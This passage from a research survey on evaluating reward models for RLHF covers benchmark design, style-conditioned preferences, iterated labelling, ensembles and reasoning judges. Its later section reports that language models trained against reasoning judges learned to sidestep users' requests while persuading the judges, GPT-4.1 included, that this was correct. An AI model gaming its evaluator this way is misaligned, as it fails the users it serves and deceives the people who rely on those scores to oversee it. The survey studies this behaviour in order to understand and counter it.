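RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Each prompt comes with several responses, usually one correct and three incorrect. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which has one incorrect response per prompt. The unseen prompts may explain some of this drop, but the format also explains some of it. A model that prefers the correct response to each incorrect one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time if those comparisons were independent.

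Most of the benchmark measures whether responses are correct rather than whether raters like them, so it is an imperfect measure of agreement with people. It is relevant here mainly because Malik and colleagues tested whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The quality of the chosen responses correlated at .87 with the benchmark score.

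The result was different when the team used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they matched the training set-up. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly helped.

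The contrast probably arises because in best-of-16 every reward model selects from the same responses, written by an unchanged language model, while in reinforcement learning each reward model influences which responses it scores next. A fixed benchmark can't contain those responses because they don't exist until training begins. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

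### When the right answer depends on who is asking

Most reward-model benchmarks assume that one response is better for everybody. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adjust when the prompt calls for a different kind of response. They described style on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. For each of 1,097 questions, they chose four very different combinations of levels and had language models write a response in each style.

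To supply the preferences, a language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best one. For a question about armed robbery, it paired a terse, highly formal definition with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation with a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt brought the total to 12 prompts per question.

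Two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, reviewed the responses and prompts, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. Zhou and Li themselves inspected a random 20% of the items. They did not collect preferences from a panel of raters, so RMGAP has no noise ceiling, and its scores measure agreement with language models' predictions of what people in various situations would want.

| Model | Right response in a pair | Right response among four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
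|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked whether each response is good | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to score each response separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The best of the 24 models was right in 69.97% of comparisons. A reward model that ignored the prompt would score 50%, because each pair of responses is compared under two prompts, one favouring the first response and the other favouring the second. If the best model seldom got both comparisons wrong, its score implies that it changed its preference to suit the prompt for only about 40% of pairs and preferred the same response under both prompts for the other 60%.

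This is the same kind of failure as matching people's verdict on a moral dilemma but not how that verdict changes. A benchmark with one generic prompt per question can't reveal it. The same Skywork model scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2, where it also chooses among four responses for most prompts. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because RewardBench 2 mostly compares correct responses with faulty ones, while all four of RMGAP's responses are meant to be good.

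Some of RMGAP's styles are odd mixtures of traits, such as casual, highly subjective and rigorously structured. Zhou and Li chose styles that differ widely from one another, not styles that are rare, so the benchmark doesn't show whether reward models do worse on unusual mixtures than on common ones. Human ratings of the items would also help, because people may disagree about which style suits a request, and reward models tend to match human ratings less well when raters disagree.

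The benchmark *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a description of a user and asked which of two responses the user would prefer. The best models were right more than 99% of the time when the description contained only the relevant values and tastes, but less than 75% of the time when it contained the user's full profile. This suggests that part of the difficulty is picking out the relevant preference from the others. Some models in Kilov's second experiment similarly overlooked morally important facts among irrelevant details.

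### Recombining attributes and changing domains

Other tests separate attributes that usually occur together, as cue-conflict images do with shape and texture. RM-Bench, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, starts with a good and a bad response to each prompt. A language model rewrites each response in plainer styles, giving a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. Pairing each version of the good response with each version of the bad one produces nine pairs. In the hardest three, the bad response has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that has learned to favour length or formatting will choose wrongly.

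An image prompt can ask for a specific combination, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. A reward model that recognises both colours and both shapes may still fail to notice that a picture shows a blue cube and a red sphere instead. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tried to reduce such errors with training pairs that focus on colours, spatial relations and counts. The researchers used several reward models to train the same image generator, then tested it on 900 prompts from a different benchmark of such combinations.

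The generator trained with the new reward model had the highest average score. Its advantage was largest on spatial relations and counts and small on colours. The same method did worse on all three without the special pairs, so the data accounted for the difference. This is good evidence that reward models can learn to handle combinations when their training data require it. But automatic systems scored the pictures, so people might see a smaller improvement.

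*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) argues that held-out examples from the training domain can't show whether a set of human preferences covers what the reward model will have to score, and tests reward models on other domains without giving them any examples from those domains. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a possible diagnostic that measures how well the training comparisons connect to the test comparisons. In an experiment with four preference datasets, this measure helped explain which reward models were accurate on a common test set, even after accounting for how far apart the models scored the responses. Calculating it requires a sample of the comparisons the reward model will face, which a developer may not have before optimisation starts.

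### Collecting new labels as the outputs change

The most direct remedy is to stop periodically, have people compare the language model's current outputs, and train a new reward model on their answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

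The gain over a single round is βd ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The formula predicts no reduction in the losses included in α, such as those from random error in the proxy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation decreased and gold scores rose, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Starting each round from the original language model was the safest choice, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

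A gold model supplied the labels in this experiment too. Using human raters would make each round more expensive, and their new labels would repeat any mistake they consistently make. If raters consistently prefer answers that sound confident, collecting more labels from them won't correct the reward model.

### Using several reward models

Another remedy, which needs no extra labels, is to train several reward models on the same labels and optimise for a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score. If three models give a response 5, 5 and 1, it counts as a 1, so a response can't score highly just because one model overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that cautious combinations eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved results by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they eliminated it only when combined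 with a penalty for moving far from the original language model. The experiment again used a gold model.

If all three reward models overrate a response, however, even the lowest of their scores is too high. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that optimising for one reward model often failed to improve the score from another trained on the same data, an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Combining models helped, especially when they were pretrained, not just fine-tuned, with different random seeds. But some kinds of over-optimisation persisted because every model in the group made similar errors.

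### Reasoning before scoring

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that did this with judges that scored immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to match its scores. On a fixed test set, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree.

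The two kinds of judges differed when Liu and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning. Language models trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern, with the gold score falling as the judge's score rose. Those trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores, which would usually count as solving the problem in a gold-model experiment.

The outputs showed that the high-scoring models had learned to avoid the user's request while persuading the judge that this was the right response. This worked on both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A small Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular creative writing benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

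Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once language models could actively manipulate a reward model. An eight-billion-parameter model has now done something close to that. The result also weakens the case for using gold models in place of human raters, because optimisation can find errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. The gold score then keeps rising when human ratings would presumably fall. Only people reading the outputs can detect this, and most of the evidence on remedies doesn't include human ratings.

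Reasoning also can't supply facts that the reward model doesn't have. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested reward models on pairs of long answers about encyclopedic, scientific and medical topics. Two reasoning models with seven billion parameters chose the better answer about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model of the same size that could look up evidence with external tools scored 91%. The tools didn't account for all of the improvement, since one of the reasoning models reached 68% without them after further training on the same data.

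The correct answer in each pair was the one a language model had written with access to a reference document, so the test measures whether a reward model identifies the answer written with a source, not the one people prefer. On two outside benchmarks, the tool-using model averaged 78.5%, while a reasoning model without tools averaged 78.1% despite using about 15 times as much training data.
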